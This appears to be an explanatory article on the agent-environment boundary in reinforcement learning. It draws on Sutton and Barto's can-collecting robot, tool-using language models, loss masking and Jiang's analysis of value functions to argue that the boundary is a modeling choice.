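# The Agent-Environment Boundary in Reinforcement Learning as a Modeling Convention

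## Reinforcement learning and its two-part picture of a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. The system tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and a procedure adjusts its later behavior so that high rewards become more common. Supervised learning instead uses examples that include the correct answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning on robots, board games and video games, and AI companies now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text.

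*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides every task into two parts. The agent chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything else, returns a new situation and a reward after each action. This division is a way of setting up a problem, and "RL agent" in this technical sense names a role that implies no mental life. In ordinary English, though, an agent acts for reasons, and a reward is something one would like to have. The vocabulary therefore makes it easy to conclude that a trained system is an agent in the ordinary sense and wants reward. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of what the formal picture contains.

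### A robot that collects cans

In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has sensors for detecting cans, an arm and gripper, a bin, a rechargeable battery, and software for navigating and moving the arm. The RL agent is only the component that reads the battery's charge level, as either high or low, and makes one high-level decision at a time. At either level, it can have the robot search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the level is low, it can also send the robot back to base to recharge.

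In one cycle, the component receives the observation "high" and outputs "search". The rest of the robot drives around for a while and picks up two cans. The component then receives a reward of 2, one point per can, and a new state, "low". On the next cycle it outputs "recharge", the reward is 0 and the state returns to "high". If it had output "search" again, the battery might have died partway, and someone would have had to rescue the robot and recharge it, with a reward of −3.

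Most of the robot, including its battery and arm, is therefore part of the environment. The reward calculation is too, because under the textbook's rule, anything the RL agent cannot change at will is part of the environment.

Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities and average rewards as letters. Simple figures make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that a period of searching brings in three cans on average and a period of waiting brings in one, and that the battery behaves like this:

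| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.6 | 3 |
| high | search | low | 0.4 | 3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.5 | 3 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A table of this sort specifies a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards, and a function giving the probability of each next state *s′* and reward *r* after action *a* in state *s*:

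$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

The Markov condition requires the present state to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. This constrains the designer's description rather than the world. If the battery drained faster after three searches in a row, a state that recorded only "high" or "low" would violate the condition, and the designer would have to add a count of recent searches.

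A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t=a \mid S_t=s\}$$

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. Usually a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The value of a state under a policy is the return one can expect on average from starting in that state and following that policy:

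$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low" with γ = 0.5, recharging earns nothing and leads to "high" one step later, so *v*(low) = 0.5 × *v*(high). Searching from "high" earns 3 and leads to "high" or "low" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so *v*(high) = 3 + 0.5 × [0.6 × *v*(high) + 0.4 × *v*(low)]. Solving these equations gives *v*(high) = 5 and *v*(low) = 2.5. Always waiting is worth only 2 in either state. Departing from the search-and-recharge policy for a single step doesn't help either. On a low battery, searching once and then returning to the policy is worth 1.875, and waiting once is worth 2.25, both less than 2.5. On a high battery, waiting once is worth 3.5, which is less than 5. With these figures the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value in any state.

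The best policy depends on both the reward and the office. If the designer sets the reward for a rescue to 0 instead of −3, searching once on a low battery is worth 3.375, and the best policy regularly drains the battery completely. An interactive version of the example, the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, behaves similarly. At its basic settings, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. With no penalty for a rescue, searching on a low battery becomes as good as recharging.

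Two equations are easy to solve, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers thousands of years, so learning methods approximate the solution.

The same loop describes the training of language models. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the prompt plus the text generated so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The environment responds by appending that token, and a verifier, one kind of grader, assigns a reward at the end. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead treats the whole response as a single action, which a learned model of human preferences scores. Both descriptions can fit the same model producing the same text.

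### Three things called "agent"

Sutton and Barto define the agent as "the learner and decision maker", but separate pieces of software can do the learning and the deciding. The robot's policy could be a small table with a row for each battery level and a probability for each action. A learning algorithm changes the table. It might start with equal probabilities, then make searching on a low battery less likely after such a search ends in a rescue. Eventually an engineer switches off the learning algorithm, copies the finished table into a hundred robots and sells them. "The agent" might now mean the learning algorithm, the table during learning, or the finished table in the robots on sale.

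The learning algorithm takes reward as an input. The table in training takes only the battery level as input, so reward affects it only through the changes that the algorithm makes. The robots on sale need not calculate reward at all. However, many methods store estimates of future return and choose the action with the highest estimate, so a finished table may contain predictions of reward even though the robot will never receive any.

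Authors disagree about whether the agent includes the learning algorithm or only the policy. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a paper on tasks with several learners, require both a policy and a learning algorithm to specify an RL agent. In *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022), a paper on controlling moving fluids, the learning algorithm is a separate optimizer that improves the agent from outside. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that people commonly use "agent" and "policy" interchangeably, but says this is conceptually incorrect. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, Eric Drexler insisted on separating the agent from the system that trains it. He argued that a training system runs agents, records the results and generates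 improved versions, and that the rewards in those runs are not rewards to the training system, for which the runs only use up resources.

For most current AI products, the relevant item is the policy after training. According to *SoftModel* (2026), developers usually update a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) during training and hold them constant once the model is in use. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) makes the same observation about "AI agents" in the commercial sense, meaning language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

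However, a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large, with its weights frozen, a store of written notes and had it repeatedly attempt simulated bank customer-service tasks. When the model could write itself lessons based only on a right-or-wrong verdict for each conversation, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it received corrections after failures, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Some part of this system is learning, and whether the notes belong to the policy or to its environment depends on where one draws the boundary.

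Some companies also keep training a model after its public release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, and the next version is trained on those users' responses.

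### Controllers and plants

Engineers use the terms "controller", "controlled system (or plant)" and "control signal". In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto explain that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead because these terms "are meaningful to a wider audience".

These engineers work in control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Its vocabulary translates almost word for word into that of reinforcement learning. A glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates the agent with a controller or decision maker, the environment with a system, and reward with the opposite of cost. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats the two fields as addressing one problem, the design of "a controller, or *policy*"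 that drives a system toward a goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually maximize expected reward, while control theorists often minimize expected cost, but setting each reward equal to minus the cost turns one into the other.

In the older language, the can-collecting robot contains a controller that reads a charge level and sends a control signal to a plant. Each can has a cost of −1 and each rescue a cost of 3. The best rule for acting does not change, and the value of 5 becomes an expected cost of −5. Far fewer people would be tempted to say that this controller wants low costs.

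The translation shows that the word "agent" adds no information to the equations. It does not prove that no RL agent wants anything, since a person steering a boat is also a controller. Sutton and Barto do not always keep to the purely technical meaning of "agent". In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, they write that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, call maximizing total reward the agent's "sole objective", and compare reward in a biological system to pleasure and pain. Yet in the same chapter they describe a component that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the machine, and they count it as a complete, goal-seeking agent. If that component qualifies, having a goal in this sense requires very little.

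### From the vocabulary to a claim about wanting

Set out in steps, the inference from the vocabulary to a claim about a trained system runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning produced this system, and the field calls such a system an agent.
2. The field defines an agent's goal as maximizing the reward it receives.
3. Therefore the system is an agent that wants reward.

People rarely state it so directly, but parts of it do circulate. In the 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler observed that discussions of AI safety sometimes treat reinforcement learning systems as agents that try to maximize reward. Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend), recalls in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* accepting throughout a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory that the method tends to create agents. Turner later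 attributed part of that confidence to the terminology.

Calling a system an RL agent does not establish that it has agency. The two-row table in the can-collecting robot fills the formal role of RL agent, and so might a large neural network that plans many steps ahead. Turner compares calling a trained policy an "agent" before examining it to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal", which may turn out to be true. Turner proposes using the neutral word "policy" and saving "agentic" until there is evidence about how the policy works, such as signs that it plans toward a goal represented inside it. Others would set a lower or higher bar for agency.

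The definition of a task also does not determine which policy a particular training run will find. The return only ranks policies by score, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states explicitly that learners rarely reach an optimal one in practice. Even a perfect score in training does not determine how a policy will behave elsewhere. Suppose the robot also learned to navigate, in an office where every can was in the kitchen. "Go to the kitchen" and "go to the cans" would earn identical rewards until somebody left a can in the hallway. The word "agent" also changes meaning between the steps. Step 2 takes its definition from a picture in which a learner receives rewards, but the system in step 1 may be a finished policy that receives none.

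Even if a trained policy chooses its actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, whether it wants reward depends on what counts as wanting. It might want reward if wanting means reliably acting to bring something about, but it might not if wanting requires that the thing matter to the system for its own sake, or that the system feel something when it succeeds or fails. Turner objects to the word "reward" because its pleasant connotations suggest in advance that a policy will seek reward, and prefers "reinforcement", which carries no such suggestion.

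## How the line between agent and environment is drawn

Sutton and Barto treat anything the RL agent cannot change "arbitrarily" as part of its environment. The word "arbitrarily" makes this a strict test, which places most of the can-collecting robot in the environment. The robot's decision component affects the battery, because searching drains it, but it cannot set the charge to any level. It can freely set only its own output, which is "search", "wait" or "recharge".

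Motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment because the agent does not fully control what they do. An RL agent that controls a robot arm might choose the voltage for each motor, but how far a joint turns also depends on friction and on the weight in the gripper, and what a camera registers depends on what is in front of it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* applies the same reasoning to people and animals and places their muscles, skeleton and sense organs in the environment, so the line usually runs somewhere inside the body. The chapter also describes a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals. The RL agent picks a target temperature, and separate control systems run the heaters. The target is an action because the agent can pick any value, but the actual temperature is part of the environment because the vat may be slow to reach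 the target.

The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An RL agent may have complete information about how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns but be unable to solve it.

Sutton and Barto compare the reward signal to the activity of neurons in a brain, not to food or any other object in the world, so they accept that an animal or robot may compute its reward internally. They still count this computation as external to the RL agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If the decision component could set its own reward to any number, the best policy would be to write large numbers instead of collecting cans. For motors, the rule describes a limit that an engineer can observe, but for reward it sets a condition that a well-posed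 task has to meet, whether or not a particular machine physically meets it.

### Four ways to describe driving

An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* asks where the line should go when the task is driving a car. It offers four possible sets of actions and leaves the observations to the reader. Suitable ones are easy to supply:

| Where the line falls | Actions | Observations | Environment |
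|---|---|---|---|
| Between brain and body | Muscle twitches | Signals from the eyes, inner ears and muscles | Limbs, car, road |
| Between body and car | Movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake | The view ahead, the speedometer, the feel of the wheel | Car, road |
| Between tires and road | Torque (turning force) on each tire | Wheel speeds, the car's position and heading | Road, other traffic |
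| Around the choice of destination | "Drive to the office", "drive to the store" | Time of day, fuel level, traffic reports | Limbs, car, road and the driver's own skill at steering |

In the first three rows, the line moves outward. The second row adds the driver's limbs to the RL agent, and the third adds the engine. In the last row, the RL agent only decides where to go. Everything that carries out the trip is part of the environment, including habits of steering and braking that most people would consider part of the driver. The length of a step also changes, from a fraction of a second for a twitch to perhaps an hour for a trip.

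The control rule does not single out one of these rows. No driver can set the torque on a tire at will, since a cold engine may not deliver it. A designer could make "requested torque" the action and move the engine into the environment. But a leg can cramp before it reaches the pedal, and a tired muscle can fail to twitch. A strict reading would keep moving the boundary inward until the only action left was a nerve signal. In practice, a designer can stop wherever the difference between the RL agent's command and the result is too small to matter for the task.

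Sutton and Barto end the exercise by asking whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one location for the boundary, or whether the choice is free. Elsewhere in the book, they give practical reasons. They write that planning a flight across a continent at the level of muscle twitches would be hopeless, but that this level may be just right for throwing darts.

In a 2016 study, Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air. They chose the agent's observations and reward largely by experiment. Of the observations they tried, the vertical acceleration of the wind and the twisting force from uneven air speeds at the two wingtips worked best together. Temperature helped little. The glider did not learn in flights of realistic length when it was rewarded for altitude gained by the end of the flight, so they based the reward at each step on the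 vertical speed and acceleration of the wind. Someone who wanted to know what birds sense, or to build an inexpensive glider, would have good reasons to prefer one of these designs, and those reasons would not depend on where the glider's "real" agent is.

### Several RL agents in one machine

A single robot can contain several RL agents, each with its own boundary. Suppose engineers give the can-collecting robot a second RL agent for navigation, which takes the current order (such as "search") and the camera images as input and sets the speed of each wheel. The order is part of the navigation agent's state. The first agent issues that order, so its environment includes the navigation agent as well as the wheels. The engineers have defined two tasks, so the boundaries can differ without contradiction.

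Sutton and Barto apply this idea to single cells. In 1972 and 1982 the physiologist A. H. Klopf proposed that each neuron adjusts its connections to receive more input that it treats as rewarding and less that it treats as punishing. If so, each neuron is an RL agent whose environment is the rest of the animal and the animal's surroundings. When many RL agents share one reward signal, each agent's environment includes all the others.

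The number of RL agents in a network of learning units is partly a matter of description. Williams proved in 1992 that if each unit separately adjusts itself by a certain rule to increase a shared reward, the network as a whole carries out a standard reinforcement learning method, with the units' combined output as its action. The same adjustments to the network's connections can therefore be described as the work of many small learners or one large learner.

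### A language model with a search engine

Language models show the same freedom in a system whose every input and output is on record. When a model answers without tools, a designer can count either each token or the whole answer as one action. With tokens as actions, all the randomness lies in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, because the environment only appends what the model wrote. With whole answers as actions, the task ends after one step, and the probability of an answer *y* with *L* tokens to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

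$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

An answer made of tokens can be treated as a series of actions, one per token, or as a single action whose probability is the product of the token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, its probability as a single action is 0.2. The choice between these descriptions determines which side of the agent-environment boundary a half-written answer falls on. It is part of the state if each token is an action, but an unfinished action inside the RL agent if the whole answer is one action.

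When a model uses tools, its transcript includes text that it did not write. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer factual questions with the help of a search engine. The model writes some reasoning, then a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding software pauses the model, sends the query, pastes the results into the transcript and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches its turn limit. A grader then checks whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

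Jin and colleagues treat the search engine as part of the environment, which fits the control rule, since the model chooses the query but not the results. The surrounding software is also part of the environment. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink," which the model did not choose, even though it is written in the first person.

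The grader also falls on the environment's side. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual programming arrangement, in which a function belonging to the environment takes the model's command and returns both the next state and the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, sorts the text of a run according to whether the model chose it. Adding the software and the grader gives this division:

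| Part of the run | Source | Side of the line | Does training adjust its probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and instructions | Designer or user | Environment | No |
| Reasoning | Model | RL agent | Yes |
| Query or other tool call | Model | RL agent | Yes |
| Error messages | Surrounding software | Environment | No |
| Search results or other tool output | Tool | Environment | No |
| Final answer | Model | RL agent | Yes |
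| Reward | Grader | Environment | No; it determines how training adjusts the rest |

The environment can contain another AI component. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) uses a separate "Toolcaller" to handle the tools and, during training, treats the Toolcaller's output to the main model as an observation.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as one action in runs like these. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Turn-PPO* that treating each token as an action works poorly for tool use. Most steps add one token to the state, but a step that completes a query adds a whole block of search results. They said this unevenness makes it harder to train the critic, an auxiliary network that estimates the expected return from each state. They instead treated each full response between two tool outputs as a single action, because the critic learned better that way, and reported better performance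 in a simulated online store and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The change affected only the training calculation and required no extra computing.

It is also unsettled whether the model's written reasoning counts as action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) presents a typical Sokoban run in which 4% of the tokens the model generated were game moves and 96% were reasoning. If each token is an action, the reasoning tokens are actions too. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), by contrast, the policy produces a reasoning trace and then an action, and only the action goes to the environment. Both treatments are compatible with *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which allows for actions that are "totally mental or computational".

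### Leaving tool output out of training

The training program receives each run as one long string of tokens, some from the model and some from its tools. It must therefore keep track of which are which. Most projects do this with a mask, a list that assigns 1 to each token the model wrote and 0 to every other token. In simplified form, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\hat{A}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

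θ is the model's weights, *yₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *Iₜ* is its entry in the mask. *Â* is positive if the run scored better than comparable runs and negative if it scored worse. Reducing the loss makes the model's own tokens more likely after a good run and less likely after a bad one. Without the mask, training on a good run would also make the search engine's text more likely, as though the model had generated it. Jin and colleagues report that masking the search results made training more stable.

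Whether training masks a passage depends on who wrote it, not on what it says. In *R-Search* (2025), the model reads documents and then writes down the evidence it draws from them. Training masks the documents but not the evidence, even though the evidence comes from the documents.

Recent experiments show that the mask is distinct from the boundary. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained models that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. It kept the reward-driven loss on the model's commands but added a second loss for predicting the terminal's output. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised the single-attempt success rate from 2.70% to 5.17% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with 14 billion. A model that had already learned from expert demonstrations barely improved, from 7.64% to 7.87%.

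Other results are mixed. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate recorded examples and to predict the terminal output in them, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-weight model ended with a single-attempt success rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.6% without the prediction training. With prediction training, an 8-billion-weight model had a lower single-attempt rate (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that training on all of the environment's output is unstable in some settings and sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning alone.

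Training the model to predict the terminal's output does not move the boundary, because the boundary marks the limit of control. The model learns more about the terminal, but the terminal still produces the output. The model can influence what it will see by choosing commands. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the prediction loss four times its usual weight, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. Even so, the model could not change the output arbitrarily, much as the can-collecting robot can influence its battery without having arbitrary control over it.

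### Weights and memory

The rule that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment is awkward to apply to a system's own weights. A trained policy cannot set its weights arbitrarily. They stay fixed unless a learning algorithm changes them. Read literally, the rule would therefore place the weights in the environment, even though they determine how the RL agent chooses actions. Counting the learning algorithm as part of the agent does not solve the problem, because the algorithm calculates each change to the weights from the observations, actions and rewards it receives and so cannot change them arbitrarily either.

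Sutton and Barto do not apply the rule this way. Their last chapter sketches a fuller design in which the agent includes the policy, a model of the world and a planner, and reward directly changes the policy. The weights are part of the agent because they make up the policy, not because the policy controls them. The rule works well for signals that might cross the boundary, such as a voltage or a camera image, but poorly for the components that produce the actions.

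The textbook has two places for memory. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, memories of past sensations can be part of the state, which the environment presents to the RL agent. In the last chapter, the environment supplies only an observation, and the agent maintains its own state by means of an update function *u*:

$$S_{t+1} = u(S_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

If the can-collecting robot remembers where it last saw a can, the first scheme puts that memory outside the RL agent and the second puts it inside.

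A language model's transcript works as a kind of memory. In a setup like *Search-R1*, the model can add to the transcript but cannot change what is already there. *AgentRL* (2025) accordingly defines the state as a pair: the state of the outside environment and the transcript so far. A file of notes that the model can edit comes closer to passing the control test, but the model only issues the editing command, and other software carries it out.

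### Whether the rule is circular

As a definition, the rule says that the environment is whatever the RL agent cannot change at will, and the RL agent is whatever is not environment. This is circular, because one must already know what the agent is to find out what it can change. In the driving example, if the RL agent is the driver's brain, it controls muscle twitches, and the limbs and car are environment. If the RL agent is the brain, body and car together, it controls the torque on the tires, and the environment begins at the road. Both boundaries fit the rule once the agent has been chosen, so the rule does not determine which to use.

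According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the line between agent and environment is settled in practice once someone has selected particular states, actions and rewards, and has thereby "identified a specific decision-making task of interest". The RL agent is then whatever selects those actions. Defining the task first keeps the rule from being circular and makes it a useful check on the design. An engineer could use it to reject a design that lists the temperature of a bioreactor as an action or lets a robot choose its own reward, but not to choose between two designs that both pass.

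Applying the rule requires first choosing a set of actions, and that choice already determines what counts as the agent. This matters little to engineers, who usually know which decisions they want a machine to learn. The rule is much less help to someone who comes across a finished system and wants to know where the agent is in it, or whether it contains one at all.

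## What changes when the line is moved

Moving the boundary on paper changes some of the quantities that reinforcement learning attributes to an agent or its task, including the value of a state and sometimes the best policy. The machine still runs the same code and makes the same choices for the same inputs.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from a common setup for Atari video games. The game produces a high-resolution image of the screen, a short piece of code shrinks it, and a neural network scores the possible moves. An engineer can count the shrinking code as part of the environment, in which case the RL agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives full-size images.

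The network is supposed to estimate the optimal action-value function, written *Q*\*. This is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then choosing the best action at every later step:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1}, a') \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\big]$$

Suppose shrinking the image erases a missile one pixel wide. If the full-size images are the states, a screen with the missile and a screen without it are different states, and staying put is worth much less when the missile is there. If the small images are the states, the two screens look identical, and staying put has a single value in between. (Strictly, the state would be the whole history of small images and moves, since one small image may not satisfy the Markov condition.) The network receives the small image and produces the same output whichever images we count as states, so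 we cannot tell from its behavior which *Q*\* it is estimating.

This result applies only when the new description leaves the computation unchanged. *Turn-PPO* proposes treating a language model's whole response, rather than each token, as one action. This changed what the critic learned, so it altered the algorithm as well as the description.

### One prediction under two descriptions

Jiang's smallest example involves a single decision, so the return is one reward. There are two equally likely contexts, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the contexts apart, so it can only predict 0.5 for both.

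A fine description has two states, with true values of 1 and 0. A coarse description has one state, in which the action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the true value is 0.5. The learner gets the same data and does the same thing in both cases, but its prediction of 0.5 is right under the coarse description and off by 0.5 in both states of the fine one.

Theorists often assume that the learner is able to represent the true *Q*\*, a condition they call realizability. It holds here under the coarse description and fails under the fine one. A more forgiving version of the standard theorem allows for some failure:

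$$v^{\text{learned}} \ \ge\ v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

The left side is the average reward of the learner's final policy, and *v*\* is the average reward of the best policy. *C* reflects how well the training data cover the possible actions, and it equals 1 here because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, which is set to 0 in this example. The last term, ε-approx, is the average squared gap between *Q*\* and the closest function the learner can represent.

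The best average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions. Under the coarse one the gap is 0, so the theorem guarantees 0.5. Under the fine one the gap is

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.5)^2 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. No reward in the example is below 0, so a guarantee of −0.5 is worthless. It is not false, since the learner does earn more than −0.5. It earns 0.5 on average under either description, having only one action to take.

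### An expert who sees too much

When there is more than one action, moving the line can also change which policy is best. Jiang proves this with a construction that a coin game can illustrate. A player enters one of two rooms, calls a coin toss and wins 1 for a correct call. The coin in the left room lands heads 90% of the time, and the coin in the right room 50% of the time. If the state leaves out how the coin landed, the best policy is to go left and call heads, which wins 0.9 on average. If the state includes how it landed, the best policy is to call whatever the coin shows. This wins 1 in either room, so the choice of room no longer matters.

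Suppose a player who cannot see the coin is trained to imitate recordings of an expert who can. The recordings contain no guidance about which room to enter, the one thing this player needs to know. Giving more weight to recordings with higher returns doesn't help, because every recording earns 1. Jiang concludes that demonstrations by an optimal policy can be completely useless to a learner with less information.

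Similar mismatches can occur in practice. Some planning methods for video games try out many continuations from the current position, which requires rewinding the game. A programmer can do this by copying the simulator's entire memory, including the random number generator, so the supposedly random events come out the same way every time. The programmer can also start over and reproduce the same screens and moves, which leaves later random events free to vary. Each method builds a particular boundary into the algorithm, so the choice affects what the system does. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such planners, and Jiang warns that a planner that uses copied memory may rely on information the network will never receive.

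Copying the whole memory comes close to an extreme that Jiang labels "boundary 0". Any reinforcement learning problem can be described so that the starting state already contains the outcome of every later random event, making everything afterwards deterministic. The *Q*\* for that description gives the values achievable by a player who knows all those outcomes in advance.

Jiang sorts the standard quantities by whether they depend on the boundary:

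| Quantity | Changes with the boundary? |
|---|---|
| The learner's output for a given input | No |
| Average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting situations | No |
| Value of a particular state under a fixed policy | Yes |
| *Q*\*, the optimal policy and its average return | Yes |
| Bellman error | Yes |

The average return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times and averaging the results, without deciding what the states are. The value of a particular state, however, depends on how the designer defines the states. The can-collecting robot's "high" state has a value of 5 when the only states are the two battery levels. If the designer added a sensor that detects whether the office has just been cleaned, "high" would split into two states, probably with different values.

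The Bellman error measures how much an estimate of a state's value differs from the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Sutton and Barto built examples showing that no amount of ordinary data is enough to determine this error for a single estimate. Jiang considers their result obvious once one sees that moving the boundary can change the error without changing the data.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the line

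Jiang also analyzed Fitted Q-Iteration, a method that learns action values by repeatedly fitting a function to a fixed set of recorded experience. The assumptions and guarantees of this analysis stay the same under every description. The analysis replaces *Q*\* with *f*\*, a function that the learner can represent and whose predictions need to be right only on average over the situations that the learner's possible policies would produce.

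In the example with contexts A and B, the constant prediction of 0.5 meets this condition, because the average reward is also 0.5. For a single decision, the new guarantee is

$$v^{\text{learned}} \ \ge\ v^{f^*} - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

where the first term on the right is the average reward of the policy that follows *f*\*. With ε at 0, this gives 0.5 under both descriptions.

A learner that minimizes squared error can reject a function that is right on average. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and the learner must choose between a function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B and one that predicts 0.6 in both. The first is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. The learner will choose the second, which is wrong on average, no matter how much data it has. Jiang therefore adds a condition ensuring that *f*\* alone minimizes squared error.

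The analysis keeps a performance guarantee for the learned policy and still requires data that cover the relevant choices. It drops both the usual equation linking each state's value to the next and any claim that the estimates are right in each individual state. It also compares the learned policy with the one based on *f*\*, rather than with the best policy a better-informed player could follow.

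In principle, one can test Jiang's assumptions with data, although checking them for every function and policy would take a lot of computation. Realizability is harder to test. If every context in a data set appears only once, rewards decided by a fresh coin toss look the same as rewards that depend on the context in some irregular pattern. Jiang proved that, in the worst case, no test on a finite data set can distinguish these possibilities much better than guessing. Someone who could repeat the same context many times would soon be able to tell them apart.

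Jiang does not recommend abandoning the standard analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

### Memory left in the environment

The amount of memory credited to an agent also depends on where the boundary is drawn. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the environment stores information that a learner would otherwise have to keep in its own memory. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. In its example, a reader folds down the corner of a page before closing a book. Seeing the folded corner later guarantees that the reader saw the page unfolded earlier.

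They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete at least one earlier observation without losing any information about what comes next. Writing *I* for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, the theorem says that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

where *H* is the full history and *H′* has one observation fewer. The proof is short. The artifact already determines the deleted observation, so deleting it removes nothing new. This requires the artifact to fix when the earlier observation occurred as well as what it was, which is more than most real traces do. A footprint rarely reveals exactly when someone made it.

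The experiments used a grid of 13 by 13 locations, each with its own faint pattern of black and white dots. A learner saw its immediate surroundings but not its own position, the walls or the goal, and earned 1 each time it reached the goal. Martin and colleagues varied the number of adjustable weights the learner had for each action, and compared grids with no path, grids with the shortest path already drawn, and grids where the learner's own movements left a fading trail. The table gives the average number of times that simple linear learners reached the goal, over 30 runs per setting:

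| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn | Learner's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, a learner with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path. The visible path helped neural networks less. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer reached the goal 4,313 times with the path, compared with 4,179 times for a network with 32 units per layer and no path.

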